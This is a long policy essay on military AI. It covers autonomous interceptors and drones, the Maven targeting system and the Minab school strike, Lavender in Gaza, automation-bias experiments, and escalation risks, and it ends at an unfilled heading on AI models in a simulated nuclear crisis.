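The same Patriots also protected people in 2003, engaging all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably so, and none of the nine missiles killed anyone in the coalition forces. The Patriots killed three airmen by mistake, but a single ballistic missile hitting a crowded camp could have killed far more people.

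Autonomy can most clearly save lives in missile defence, where people are often too slow to respond. A ship may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Schmitt, 2013) lists Patriot, the Aegis system on American warships and Israel's Iron Dome rocket defence as human-supervised autonomous systems. Interceptor drones that find other drones by themselves extend this approach to cheaper threats. Long-range weapons kill so many civilians in Ukraine that even slightly better interception could save many lives.

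Interceptors also usually operate where most of their possible targets are weapons. Ukraine closed its airspace to civilian flights in February 2022, and since then a fast object heading for Kyiv has very probably been a weapon. Drones carry no people, so if the software mistakes one for another, nobody on board is killed. The danger rises sharply where airliners are still flying. In January 2020, an Iranian air-defence crew mistook a Ukrainian airliner for an incoming missile and killed all 176 people on board. That was a human error, but an automated system with criteria as broad as Patriot's could make it too.

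The number of lives interceptors save is less certain than their makers suggest. The American missile-defence system THAAD hit 12 out of 12 targets in tests between 2007 and 2015, but *Exquisite Defense Fails in Practice*, from the Washington watchdog group POGO, argues that THAAD and Patriot have both struggled to match their reputations in combat. Still, a system that stops only half the missiles aimed at a city is worth having, whereas an attack drone with the same error rate endangers everyone nearby.

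### The case that machines would kill fewer civilians

The humanitarian argument for autonomous weapons that attack people or vehicles begins with how badly people behave in war. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has long made this argument. His *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* attributes war crimes partly to revenge, fear, frustration and poor training. A machine feels no fear or anger. It also does not need to protect itself, so its designers can make it hold fire when it is unsure, even if that means losing the machine. A frightened soldier at a checkpoint who sees a car approaching too fast may not feel able to take that risk.

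Arkin also argues that machines can avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information into what they already expect. His example is Iran Air flight 655, an airliner that the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending, as an attacking fighter might. The mistake was the crew's, whereas in the Tornado case people trusted a system that was wrong.

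The American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 was also a human error, but it supports Arkin's argument less. Analysts followed a white Toyota for hours and decided that its driver, who worked for an aid organisation, was preparing a bombing. The missile they launched killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The analysts recognised the car but misjudged what the driver was doing, and recognition software is bad at that kind of judgment. A machine that combined more sources of information might have avoided the mistake, or it might have produced the same wrong conclusion sooner.

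Autonomous weapons can also replace weapons that cannot detect what is in front of them. An artillery shell lands where the gunner aimed it, even if a bystander has since walked into the street. Some experts told Kramer that future weapons should be required to have AI because a weapon that can detect its surroundings can make a decision before it strikes, even if not always a perfect one. A drone could, for instance, abort when its camera shows a school bus. It also needs no soldier nearby, so fewer of the attacker's soldiers are exposed to enemy fire.

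An army could get much of this benefit without letting the machine choose its target. A person could select a building, and the software could be limited to cancelling the attack if it detected children or an ambulance. If it cancelled by mistake, the army would waste a drone. If it failed to cancel, the result would be no worse than with a weapon without sensors. A remote pilot can also abort, as long as the link holds. So the fact that shells cannot detect bystanders is a stronger argument for better sensors and an automatic veto than for autonomous selection.

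Schmitt, then at the US Naval War College, makes a narrower argument against a ban. A rifle is lawful even though a soldier can use it to murder a civilian, and he argues that most autonomous weapons should likewise be judged by how they are used. Banning them based on guesses about their future form would rule out any that might harm fewer civilians than existing weapons do. In 2013 he could fairly say that no such weapons had gone beyond the design stage. Russia has since used them, so regulators no longer have to rely entirely on guesses, but his point that they should be compared with the alternatives still stands.

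Heller (2023) went further and predicted that autonomous weapons would eventually comply with the law of war better than soldiers ever have. His later article sets a more useful test. An army should use an autonomous weapon only where it complies at least as well as human soldiers would, and the state that wants to use it must show this. Heller thinks that machines may pass this test soon in the air and at sea, but that in close fighting in dense cities it may take decades or never happen.

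He also answers the objection that no test can prepare a machine for war. He argues that no training can fully prepare a soldier either, because an army can't make recruits face a realistic fear of death, and that software can go through far more simulated situations than any soldier will ever experience. His argument is persuasive about practice and speed. But the European test showed that more practice in one setting can make a model worse in another, whereas a soldier who has trained in a forest can usually still recognize a person in a city.

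Arkin is more cautious than many people who quote him. He says that his prototype has run only in simulation and is far from ready for the field, and that machines will outperform soldiers "not soon and not easily". He has supported a moratorium until the technology meets international standards. In a later exchange, he recommended limiting autonomous weapons to high-intensity wars between states and to specialised missions, such as protecting a perimeter in a demilitarised zone, a very different setting from a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia.

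### More strikes, and more obedient weapons

A weapon that makes fewer mistakes per attack can still kill more civilians if armies attack more often. Suppose pilots carry out 1,000 attacks and 100 of them, or 10 per cent, kill a civilian. If autonomous drones halve that rate to 5 per cent but also allow the army to launch 4,000 attacks, 200 attacks will kill a civilian. A lower error rate reduces the total only if the number of attacks grows by a smaller factor than the rate falls.

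Such growth is plausible, because removing the need for a pilot is one of the main reasons to automate drones. Schwarz and Renic argue that military targeting systems already prioritize speed and volume, and that the weapons must be judged by how armies use them. The calculation would change if the extra drone attacks replaced artillery fire that would have killed more people. In Ukraine, piloted drones seem to have replaced some shelling but also added deaths, which is a reason not to assume that autonomous drones would only replace shelling.

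The humanitarian case also assumes a commander who wants to spare civilians. The machine Arkin describes would not kill out of revenge, but a commander could use it to take revenge. If a commander wants to kill civilians, software that recognises people reliably makes the killing more efficient, and there is no pilot who could refuse, miss on purpose or talk to a journalist later. In *Faster, not wiser*, Moffett (2026) writes that the people who set the Zaporizhzhia drones to treat all fuel canisters as targets probably committed a war crime.

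In some armies, soldiers' refusal to attack civilians is only a weak protection, as the attacks in Kherson showed. But a campaign with human pilots needs hundreds of people, and some of them will hesitate or leak videos of the attacks.

Restraint also matters when everyone obeys the law. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, accept for the sake of argument that machines might follow the law of war better than soldiers. They object that the law permits attacks on enemy soldiers but does not require them, and that machines would systematically use all the force it allows. For example, a sniper may legally shoot an enemy soldier who is washing his clothes, but sometimes chooses not to. Heller replies that sparing someone can have unintended consequences, and that compassion comes with biases about who deserves it. He may be right about the biases, but a soldier who spares a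 conscript saves a life, at least for now. Designers would have to build such mercy into a machine deliberately, against the wishes of most buyers.

Some critics would reject autonomous weapons even if they saved lives. In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow concedes that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than its opponents admit, but he still concludes that it is unethical. His argument is about how people should treat one another in war, so error rates can't settle it. Whether Heller or his critics are right about human safety depends mostly on facts that nobody has yet collected.

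### The data that would settle it

The most useful figure would be the number of civilians killed per attack, for autonomous drones and for the weapons they replace, against similar targets in similar places. Comparing autonomous drones at a trench line with piloted drones in a town would mostly measure the effect of location. Researchers would also need the total number of attacks of each type, because total deaths can rise even when deaths per attack fall. They would also need records of attacks that the software aborted, since the promised benefit would appear there.

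If piloted drones killed a civilian in 10 per cent of attacks and autonomous ones in 5 per cent, investigators would need to examine only about 430 attacks of each type to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. Russia may have launched that many V2Us in two weeks in 2025. Detecting a smaller difference would require examining many more attacks.

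Existing records can't show whether autonomous weapons kill fewer bystanders than weapons aimed by people. The UN does not count attacks that killed no civilians or sort drones by how they chose their targets, and the drones rarely leave usable evidence. An army could send a second drone to film the area before and after a sample of attacks, then let independent investigators check the footage. The sample would have to include failures, which armies and manufacturers have strong reasons to leave out.

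There are no good statistics on human targeting errors either. Bo, replying to Heller's 2023 article, objected that this makes it hard to compare AI errors with human ones. Heller calls this a legitimate concern and points to psychological experiments and to figures on how accurately soldiers shoot. Those are useful, but a soldier can shoot accurately at the wrong person. Better evidence may already exist, because drone pilots in Ukraine see their targets through cameras and often record the attacks. Both armies could use those recordings to estimate how often their pilots kill civilians.

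## AI-generated target lists and human approval

Officially, an American officer reviews every target before an attack, including targets proposed by software. The war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026 put that review under great pressure. O'Connor reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that the opening American and Israeli attack hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours with the help of AI. One of them was a primary school in the southern city of Minab, where the strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

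### How the Maven Smart System works

The American targeting support system in that war was the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 by using image recognition to sort through drone footage. It now covers most of the kill chain. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes roughly these steps:

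1. The software gathers radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data, and combines them into one picture of the battlefield.
2. A commander asks for a category of target, such as missile batteries or communications nodes, and the software lists the sites it has for that category.
3. It ranks the sites by strategic importance.
4. For each site, it works out which unit is best placed to attack, from which direction and with which weapon.
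5. The commander selects a target and a plan of attack by clicking on a screen.
6. After the strike, the software goes through the damage reports and produces a new list.

The last step can take minutes. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that commanders previously had to consult eight or nine systems. In late 2024 Maven also gained Anthropic's Claude, which helps generate and rank the lists. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic in a dispute over military uses of its models and recruited OpenAI and others to take over that work.

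Each step relies on the one before. Once a building is recorded as military, the software can rank it and choose a missile for it, and Klare describes no later step that rechecks what the building is. A wrong label can therefore reach the commander's screen with a priority, a weapon and a plan attached, which makes it look more thoroughly examined than it is.

Maven's image recognition is one possible source of wrong labels. It identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent of the time in bad weather or poor visibility, according to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times. Human analysts were correct 84 per cent of the time. But a building that has stood for decades usually has a database entry already, and the age of that entry can matter more than the software's accuracy.

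### How much time a reviewer has

Maven suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The number of targets struck was similar, but the two lists may have differed, so commanders did not necessarily accept every suggestion. By 8 April, after 38 days, the White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck, an average of about 342 a day.

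If 1,000 targets pass through a single queue in 24 hours, one comes up for approval every 86 seconds. Several reviewers working on different targets have more time for each. In hours, it is

t = 24 × n / T

where n is the number of reviewers on duty at any moment and T the number of targets that day. The table uses invented numbers of reviewers.

| Reviewers on duty | Time per target at 1,000 a day | Time per target at 342 a day |
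|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | 4 minutes |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 84 minutes |
| 100 | 2.4 hours | 7 hours |

Keeping 20 people on duty around the clock takes 60 people in eight-hour shifts. If two of them must check each target independently, each check can last about 14 minutes instead of 29. Such staff are hard to find. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once ran Project Maven, told the *Los Angeles Times* that targeting had declined as a career over two decades and that by 2017 he could barely fill the posts.

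The calculation is a simplification, because much of the review can happen before a war. American officials had been developing targets in Iran for several years and reportedly added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. Reviewers may have had months for some first-day targets and only hours for others. Time is most limited for targets that appear during the fighting and for any last check that an old target still matches its file.

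More time also helps only if reviewers use it to check new information. A reviewer who spends 29 minutes reading an outdated file will reach the same wrong answer as one who spends 86 seconds on it.

The number of mistaken strikes depends on three quantities:

mistaken strikes = N × e × (1 − c)

The number of wrong targets an army attacks depends on how many targets are put forward, what share of them are wrong, and what share of the wrong ones reviewers catch. Suppose an army considers 13,000 targets and one in 200 is wrong, for a total of 65 wrong targets. If reviewers catch 80 per cent of them, the army attacks 13; if hurry and misplaced trust lower the catch rate to 40 per cent, it attacks 39. Faster software increases the number of targets put forward, and it may also lower the catch rate because reviewers have less time for each target.

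Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor that reviewers have very little time to make sure a target is legitimate, and that because software now does so much of the work of combining intelligence, a flaw in its design can have outsized effects. He added that leaders have confused the number of strikes with success. By July, Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the region, had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, but the war was still going on in November.

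### The strike on the school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood next to a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's military. The school taught boys on the ground floor and girls upstairs, though news reports often call it a girls' school. Airwars (2026), a British organisation that records civilian harm, has assembled the fullest account of the attack from witnesses, relatives and local media.

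When the war began that morning, the school announced that it was closing. Many parents had half an hour or less to fetch their children before the first missile hit. The principal moved a group of pupils into the prayer room and phoned their parents, and a second missile struck that room. Accounts differ on whether there was a third missile and on the time of the attack, which ranges from shortly after 10 to about 11.20.

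The early death tolls were higher than the later ones. Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165 dead in March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) at least 175, and Iranian state media 168. On 9 April the Minab prosecutor reduced the official figure to 156: 120 pupils (73 boys and 47 girls), 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month fetus. In October, Airwars listed at least 157 dead by name, including 123 children, none older than 13.

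The later figures are more reliable because the prosecutor's office and Airwars worked from names. At first nobody could identify about 40 per cent of the bodies, and some relatives had to recognise a child by a sock or a pencil case. Egypt Independent reports a state media figure of 168 children and 14 adults, which is hard to reconcile with either list. The 168 may be an early total of all deaths, not the number of children.

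There is little doubt that the United States fired the missile. Investigators identified it as a Tomahawk cruise missile, and the United States is the only party to the war known to have them, as ProPublica notes. On 7 March, President Trump blamed Iran without giving evidence. An official told Michigan Public that a preliminary US assessment had found the United States at fault. The military has since said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base.

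The missiles hit where they were aimed. Human Rights Watch (2026) found that the damage was consistent with accurate guided weapons, not ones whose guidance had failed. A UN fact-finding mission on Iran concluded in September that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The mistake came earlier, when a person or a system treated the building as a military target.

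### The database entry and the missing note

The school building had once been part of the IRGC base. Between 2013 and 2016, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a fence was built between the school and the base, the watchtowers were removed and three public entrances were opened. The walls were painted in bright colours and a sports field was painted on the asphalt. All of this was visible in satellite images that anyone could buy. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reports that the school also had a colourful website and had been online for years.

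The Defense Intelligence Agency, which maintains the official American target database, still labelled the building as part of the base. Officers at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, reportedly drew up the coordinates from that label without checking it against current images.

At least one American, an intelligence analyst, had noticed the change and recorded it in 2019, but in a digital tool that wasn't connected to the official database, so the note never reached the commanders. The Decoder cites the *Los Angeles Times* for this account. The newspaper also found that people had reviewed the building several times but nobody had updated its entry. The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late, even though the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies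 for Congress, pointed out long-standing faults in the system in 2020.

Two safeguards remained. American doctrine requires officers to confirm what a target is now, and a military lawyer reviews the plan. But a lawyer who reads the same outdated label will find nothing wrong with it. A separate, optional process called target vetting checks the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. It is unclear whether Central Command vetted this target.

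### An investigation without a published report

The Pentagon opened a formal investigation into the Iran school strike in March, and the investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April. An official told Egypt Independent that publication was then delayed because the failures went back years and needed further examination. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). By then, a US official had told Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that missiles had hit the school. As of 26 November, nearly nine months after the strike, the Pentagon had not published its report.

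The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) quotes the mission as calling the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence" and finding that the United States had acted recklessly. The mission concluded that American forces meant to hit the building, but it did not conclude that they knew it was full of children. The White House rejected the findings and accused the UN Human Rights Council, which set up the mission, of "spouting unserious nonsense for decades".

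Just Security's earlier, more cautious legal analysis argued that an honest mistake caused by an old database entry would probably not be a war crime under the statute of the International Criminal Court, which generally requires intent and knowledge. But it also found that an army with time to plan, attacking a fixed building visible from space, had hardly done "everything feasible" to verify its target.

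### Human error or AI?

American officials have mostly blamed people for the Iran school strike. On 11 March, some told *The New York Times* that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they described as "human error in wartime". Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* relies on unnamed sources to reach the same conclusion and says early speculation about AI was wrong.

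There is a good argument for this view. The Minab site's label was wrong years before Claude became part of Maven. Human analysts reviewed the site without correcting its entry, and human officers trusted it. An army that planned with paper lists could have bombed the same building. In 1999 American aircraft hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because planners had used an outdated map.

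Other accounts give software a larger role. O'Connor writes that several news organisations, citing US officials, attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and an over-reliance on AI. According to Klare's summary of the preliminary assessment, the site had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, although he also says that AI's role is unclear. Central Command declined to tell The Philadelphia Inquirer whether AI had played any part.

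Software could have contributed without making the original mistake. It could have taken the old label from the database and presented it with a rank and a recommended weapon, which Just Security suggests would have made the label seem better supported by analysis than it was. The speed of the campaign could also have discouraged officers from opening the file and looking at a recent picture. Both possibilities are consistent with the official account of human error, because an officer who trusts a program too much has also made a human error.

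The Pentagon's investigators may be able to settle the question. They would need to know when the building was first added to the target list for the opening attack, whether Maven or a person added it, and what the approving officer saw. If planners had chosen it by hand years earlier and nobody had reviewed the choice since, AI probably made little difference. If Maven proposed it or raised its priority in the last weeks, and officers accepted it because Maven had done so, it would be fair to call that over-reliance. Until those facts are public, the deaths at the school can be attributed to bad intelligence, but AI is only a possible cause.

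Maven's earlier record does not settle the question either. During the 2019 American raid in Syria on the leader of Islamic State, its software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and tore off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports this case and finds no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where the Americans introduced it in late 2017. Harm there increased, but the United States had also loosened its rules for strikes that year, so the increase is weak evidence about the software's effect.

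Up to three civilians reportedly died in the first strikes that the US military publicly linked to Maven, in Iraq in early 2024. According to Airwars, the Department of Defense later admitted one civilian casualty. These cases don't show how many civilians the same attacks would have harmed without Maven.

### Lavender in Gaza

The best-known claims about officers approving an AI's list with little review come from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published *Lavender* in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described a program called Lavender that scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Early in the war that began in October 2023, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

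According to these officers, intelligence staff checked several hundred of the names by hand and found that about 90 per cent had a link to Hamas. The army then allowed wide use of the lists. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. At that speed, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. If the 10 per cent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it had no such link.

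Civilians were also in danger when the target was correctly identified. The officers said the army often bombed suspected junior militants at home, at night, with their families, and that in the first weeks it accepted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians for each one. If an army attacks 100 correctly identified men and kills five bystanders each time, 500 bystanders die without any recognition error. Commanders, not software, set the limit on civilian deaths, but a long target list gave them far more occasions to apply it.

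The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one. It said the program was only a database for cross-checking intelligence sources and that analysts had to examine each target independently. The two accounts overlap somewhat, since a database that combines sources can also produce a ranked list, but they differ on whether officers treated the result as a lead to check or as a decision.

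Later reporting supported part of Abraham's account. In December 2024 *The New York Times* reported that an order issued on the first day of the war had let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike, and that the military often estimated how many people were in a building from mobile phone use across the wider neighbourhood. In August 2025 *The Guardian*, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that an Israeli intelligence database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead by May 2025, when the Gaza health ministry counted about 53,000 deaths. Named fighters were therefore about 17 per cent of the dead. The true share of fighters was probably higher, because some were not in the database. The Israeli military disputed the figures. None of this reporting shows how many people died because Lavender had listed them.

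### Experiments on automation bias

Researchers can test automation bias by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they follow it. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) did this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some then received advice labeled as coming from a human analyst or an AI, with varying descriptions of how reliable that source was, and could change their answers.

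Participants with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew most. The difficulty of the pictures and participants' self-confidence also affected their responses. Giving army officers a short introduction to AI may therefore make them trust it more without teaching them when they shouldn't. But the participants were members of the public, and their decisions did not put lives at risk.

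Holbrook and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, studied a task closer to a strike decision. Participants saw a rapid series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then had to say how one of them had been marked and whether to fire a missile. A robot then gave its opinion, and participants could change their answers. They did not know that the robot's opinions were random. When it disagreed, they reversed their identification in 58 per cent of cases in the first experiment and 67 per cent in the second. The robot's advice lowered their accuracy from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent.

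This is strong evidence that people defer to a machine when they are unsure of what they saw, but weaker evidence about target review, because participants saw each picture for less than a second and could not look again. An officer reviewing a target can re-examine a satellite image if there is time and somebody has ordered a recent one.

Faulty AI advice can mislead experts too. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) asked 44 doctors who had completed training in AI to work through six medical cases, with the option of consulting a language model's advice. For half the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73 per cent for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 85 per cent for the others. Diagnosis differs from targeting, but these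 doctors were judging cases in their own field and had much more than 86 seconds for each.

If a program is right more often than its reviewer, a reviewer who usually accepts its answer will make fewer errors than one who ignores it. But the review exists to catch the cases in which the program is wrong, and these experiments measured how reviewers did in those cases. Automation bias lowers c in the formula above. The experiments cannot provide a value of c for Central Command, because none of them used its officers, its software or its time pressure.

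The Patriot crew that shot down a British jet in 2003 had the same difficulty in a real war, because nothing on their screen contradicted the system's classification. An officer reviewing Minab apparently had a file with no contradictory information either. Telling people to be more sceptical helps little if the information that would justify their doubts is in another database.

### Could linked databases and automatic checks prevent it?

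Other targeting experts see Minab as a reason for more automation. If the 2019 analyst's tool had been linked to the official database, the note would have appeared in the building's entry. People interviewed by the *Los Angeles Times* proposed a program that would compare every target with public maps such as Google Maps and flag any that coincide with a school, clinic or mosque. The Decoder reports that the Pentagon has since announced an AI initiative with a similar aim.

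This argument is very strong for Minab, because the school was on public maps and had a website, so even a crude comparison would probably have found it. A computer can compare 13,000 targets with a map in an afternoon, whereas people would take longer and get bored. Suppose it flags 5 per cent of them, or 650, most of them false alarms. If each takes an hour to examine, 20 reviewers can finish in about 33 hours. A system that proposed targets more slowly but checked them this way would save more lives than a faster one without the checks.

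The check works best for fixed buildings with a public use. It would do little to protect a family that recently moved into an empty house, or the relatives of a man on Lavender's list, because no map shows who is at home. Public maps are also patchy in poor or closed countries. An enemy that knows about the check can label a barracks as a school, and if that happens often, reviewers will learn to dismiss the warnings.

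Linking databases can spread mistakes as well as corrections. If three databases copied their entry from the same old record, a program may count them as three sources that agree. To avoid this, the software has to track where each piece of information came from and how old it is. It would also help to require that somebody look at an image from, say, the past month before any strike on a fixed building. In Minab the images were reportedly seven years old.

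An automatic check would protect civilians much better if it also kept a flagged target off the list until a named officer had cleared it, because a warning alone may not stop a strike. The 2019 note was in effect a warning, and the officials O'Connor cites speak of others that people ignored. Commanders may resist a mandatory hold because it would slow them down, and vetting is already optional. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such protections in their AI tools and so don't get them.

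Lewis is more worried that nobody checks the results afterwards, because an army that does not look for its mistakes cannot tell whether its software makes them more or less common. *The New York Times* documented damage to 22 schools and 17 healthcare institutions in Iran. Cooper said that none of these cases except Minab involved an American weapon, according to Airwars (2026). He may be right, since Israel was bombing Iran too, but outsiders cannot test the claim without the strike records. Those records would also show how often officers rejected Maven's suggestions, the most direct measure of whether their approval was more than a formality.

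## Whether autonomous weapons and military AI make wars more likely or larger

A decision to go to war can kill hundreds of thousands of people, far more than a wrong entry on a target list, which can kill everyone in a building. Military AI could influence such decisions in three ways. Leaders may use force more readily when they can risk machines instead of their own soldiers. Automated systems on opposing sides may react to each other faster than people can step in. And officials who ask an AI model for advice may get more violent options than a human adviser would have offered. Most of the evidence comes from games and simulations, and some of it suggests that unmanned weapons can also calm a crisis.

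### When there is no crew to lose

On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an American RQ-4 Global Hawk, a surveillance drone that cost about 130 million dollars and had nobody on board. The United States responded with a cyberattack instead of bombs. President Trump said a crew "would have made a big, big difference". The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) also credits the lack of a crew with keeping the incident from becoming a wider war. That is probably right, but by his own account Trump called off air strikes only ten minutes before they were due, after hearing that about 150 people might die.

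Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, describes a similar contrast. When Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Such pairs suggest that states retaliate less when they lose an uncrewed aircraft, but other things may have changed between the two incidents.

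Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, ran a wargame, in which players make decisions in an invented conflict, to isolate the effect of the crew. He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams, which played American planners. A fictional country, Katunia, had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft, and each team had 30 minutes to propose a response. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three read the same story, except that the aircraft was an MC-12 and its crew of four had died.

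All three teams that lost a crew proposed military strikes. "The gloves are off," said an army colonel on one of them. None of the teams that lost a drone proposed strikes. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one of their officers said. These teams preferred diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force.

If three of the seven teams would have proposed strikes whatever they read, the chance that all three would be assigned to the crewed group is 1 in 35. So the result is unlikely to be luck, but seven teams are too few to measure the size of the effect. Even if each drone team had a 50 per cent chance of favouring a strike, there would be about a 6 per cent chance that all four declined. American officers in a survey of 158 also favoured a stronger response to the loss of a crewed aircraft than to the loss of a drone, even when the pilot survived.

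But drones are also easier to send because losing one matters less. Lin-Greenberg cites studies in which presidents, security officials and the American public were more willing to deploy drones than crewed aircraft. Another wargame he ran suggested that leaders are also more willing to shoot down a rival's drones. Drones could therefore cause more incidents, each less likely to lead to war. In his book, according to MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, he writes that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder", the range of steps from a protest to all-out war.

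Whether this makes war more or less likely overall depends on how many more aircraft are shot down and how much less likely each loss is to provoke retaliation. Suppose a country flies 100 crewed patrols a year near a rival, which shoots down one of them. The country then switches to drones, flies 400 patrols and loses eight. The switch makes retaliatory strikes less likely only if each lost drone is less than one-eighth as likely to provoke them as a lost crew. Nobody knows the real ratio. Lin-Greenberg also expects restraint to weaken if a country keeps losing drones, especially if it has few of them.

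These findings apply only partly to autonomous weapons. Lin-Greenberg's players had lost an unarmed surveillance drone, and nobody had died. If an autonomous drone crosses a border and kills twenty guards, the country that sent it has lost only a machine, but the other country has lost twenty people and has the same reasons for anger as the teams that lost a crew.

There is less evidence that drones make leaders continue wars they would otherwise have ended. Lin-Greenberg cites an argument that cheap drones, used alongside ordinary forces, help states break a stalemate and so reopen frozen conflicts. Azerbaijan's drone-heavy war for Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020 fits this argument. But Azerbaijan lost nearly 3,000 soldiers, so drones did not keep the death toll low, and they have not done so in Ukraine either.

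### When machines react to machines

The usual analogy for a war that starts too fast for people to stop is the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. That afternoon, an investment fund's program began selling about $4 billion of contracts tied to American share prices. It sold faster when trading volume rose, regardless of price. Other firms' programs bought the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another, which increased trading volume and made the first program sell faster. The Dow Jones index fell almost 1,000 points, mostly within minutes, then recovered more than half of that by the end of the day. No one intended the crash, and each program did what its owner had set it to do.

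A "flash war" would work similarly. One side's drone moves towards a border, the other side's air-defence software treats it as an attack and fires, and the first side's software fires back. A simple model separates two things that people often confuse. Suppose each side responds to every attack with an attack k times as large. After n responses, the violence has changed by a factor of

k^n

If k is 0.8, the exchange dies out. If k is 1.2, it grows to about 237 times its original size after thirty responses. At one response a day, thirty responses take a month, which gives leaders time to telephone each other. At one response every two seconds, they take a minute. Whether a conflict grows depends on k rather than speed, but faster responses leave people less time to lower k.

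Some differences between war and the stock market seem to make such spirals less likely in war. Missiles take minutes to arrive, launchers run out of them, and most armies do not let software open fire across a border in peacetime. Other differences make war more dangerous. In 2010 the exchange's software halted trading in the contracts for five seconds, after which prices began to recover, and exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at the most absurd prices. No one has similar power to pause two armies, and deaths cannot be undone. Falling prices also attract buyers, who stop the fall, whereas a country under attack tends to prepare for more attacks.

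The best-known experimental evidence comes from a wargame that RAND, an American research organisation, described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Players commanded forces that included autonomous systems, and the systems' speed led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also changed how much autonomy their systems had in order to show resolve, which is troubling because it means giving up control when a mistake would matter most. RAND adds that machines will probably be worse than people at recognising signals that the other side wants to de-escalate, such as a ship turning away. This single exploratory game can show that such escalation is possible, but not how often it would happen.

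Crisis simulations that CSIS ran in 2023 gave less cause for concern. In a randomised trial, CSIS varied how much AI a rival great power appeared to have. According to CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, this had no observable effect on the players' strategies. Merely knowing that an opponent uses AI may therefore do little to change how people behave. This doesn't contradict RAND's finding, which concerned machines that acted before people had decided anything.

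Human leaders and commanders started the wars in Ukraine, Sudan and Iran, the recent wars in which drones and targeting software have played the largest part. In 2003, US Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft, including a British jet, which is a closer precedent for an accident that happens too fast for people to stop. The loss of the British jet led to an inquiry because the two countries were allies. The same mistake between hostile states in a crisis could have led to retaliation.

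Some precautions don't require an agreement with the enemy. Breaking Defense reports on a game run by the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution about encounters between American and Chinese uncrewed craft. The participating experts found existing rules for avoiding collisions ambiguous or inapplicable when nobody is on board. They concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety rules for such craft even if China refuses to, or agrees and then cheats. That makes sense because a spiral needs both sides to keep it going, so lowering k on one side slows it.

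### AI models in a simulated nuclear crisis

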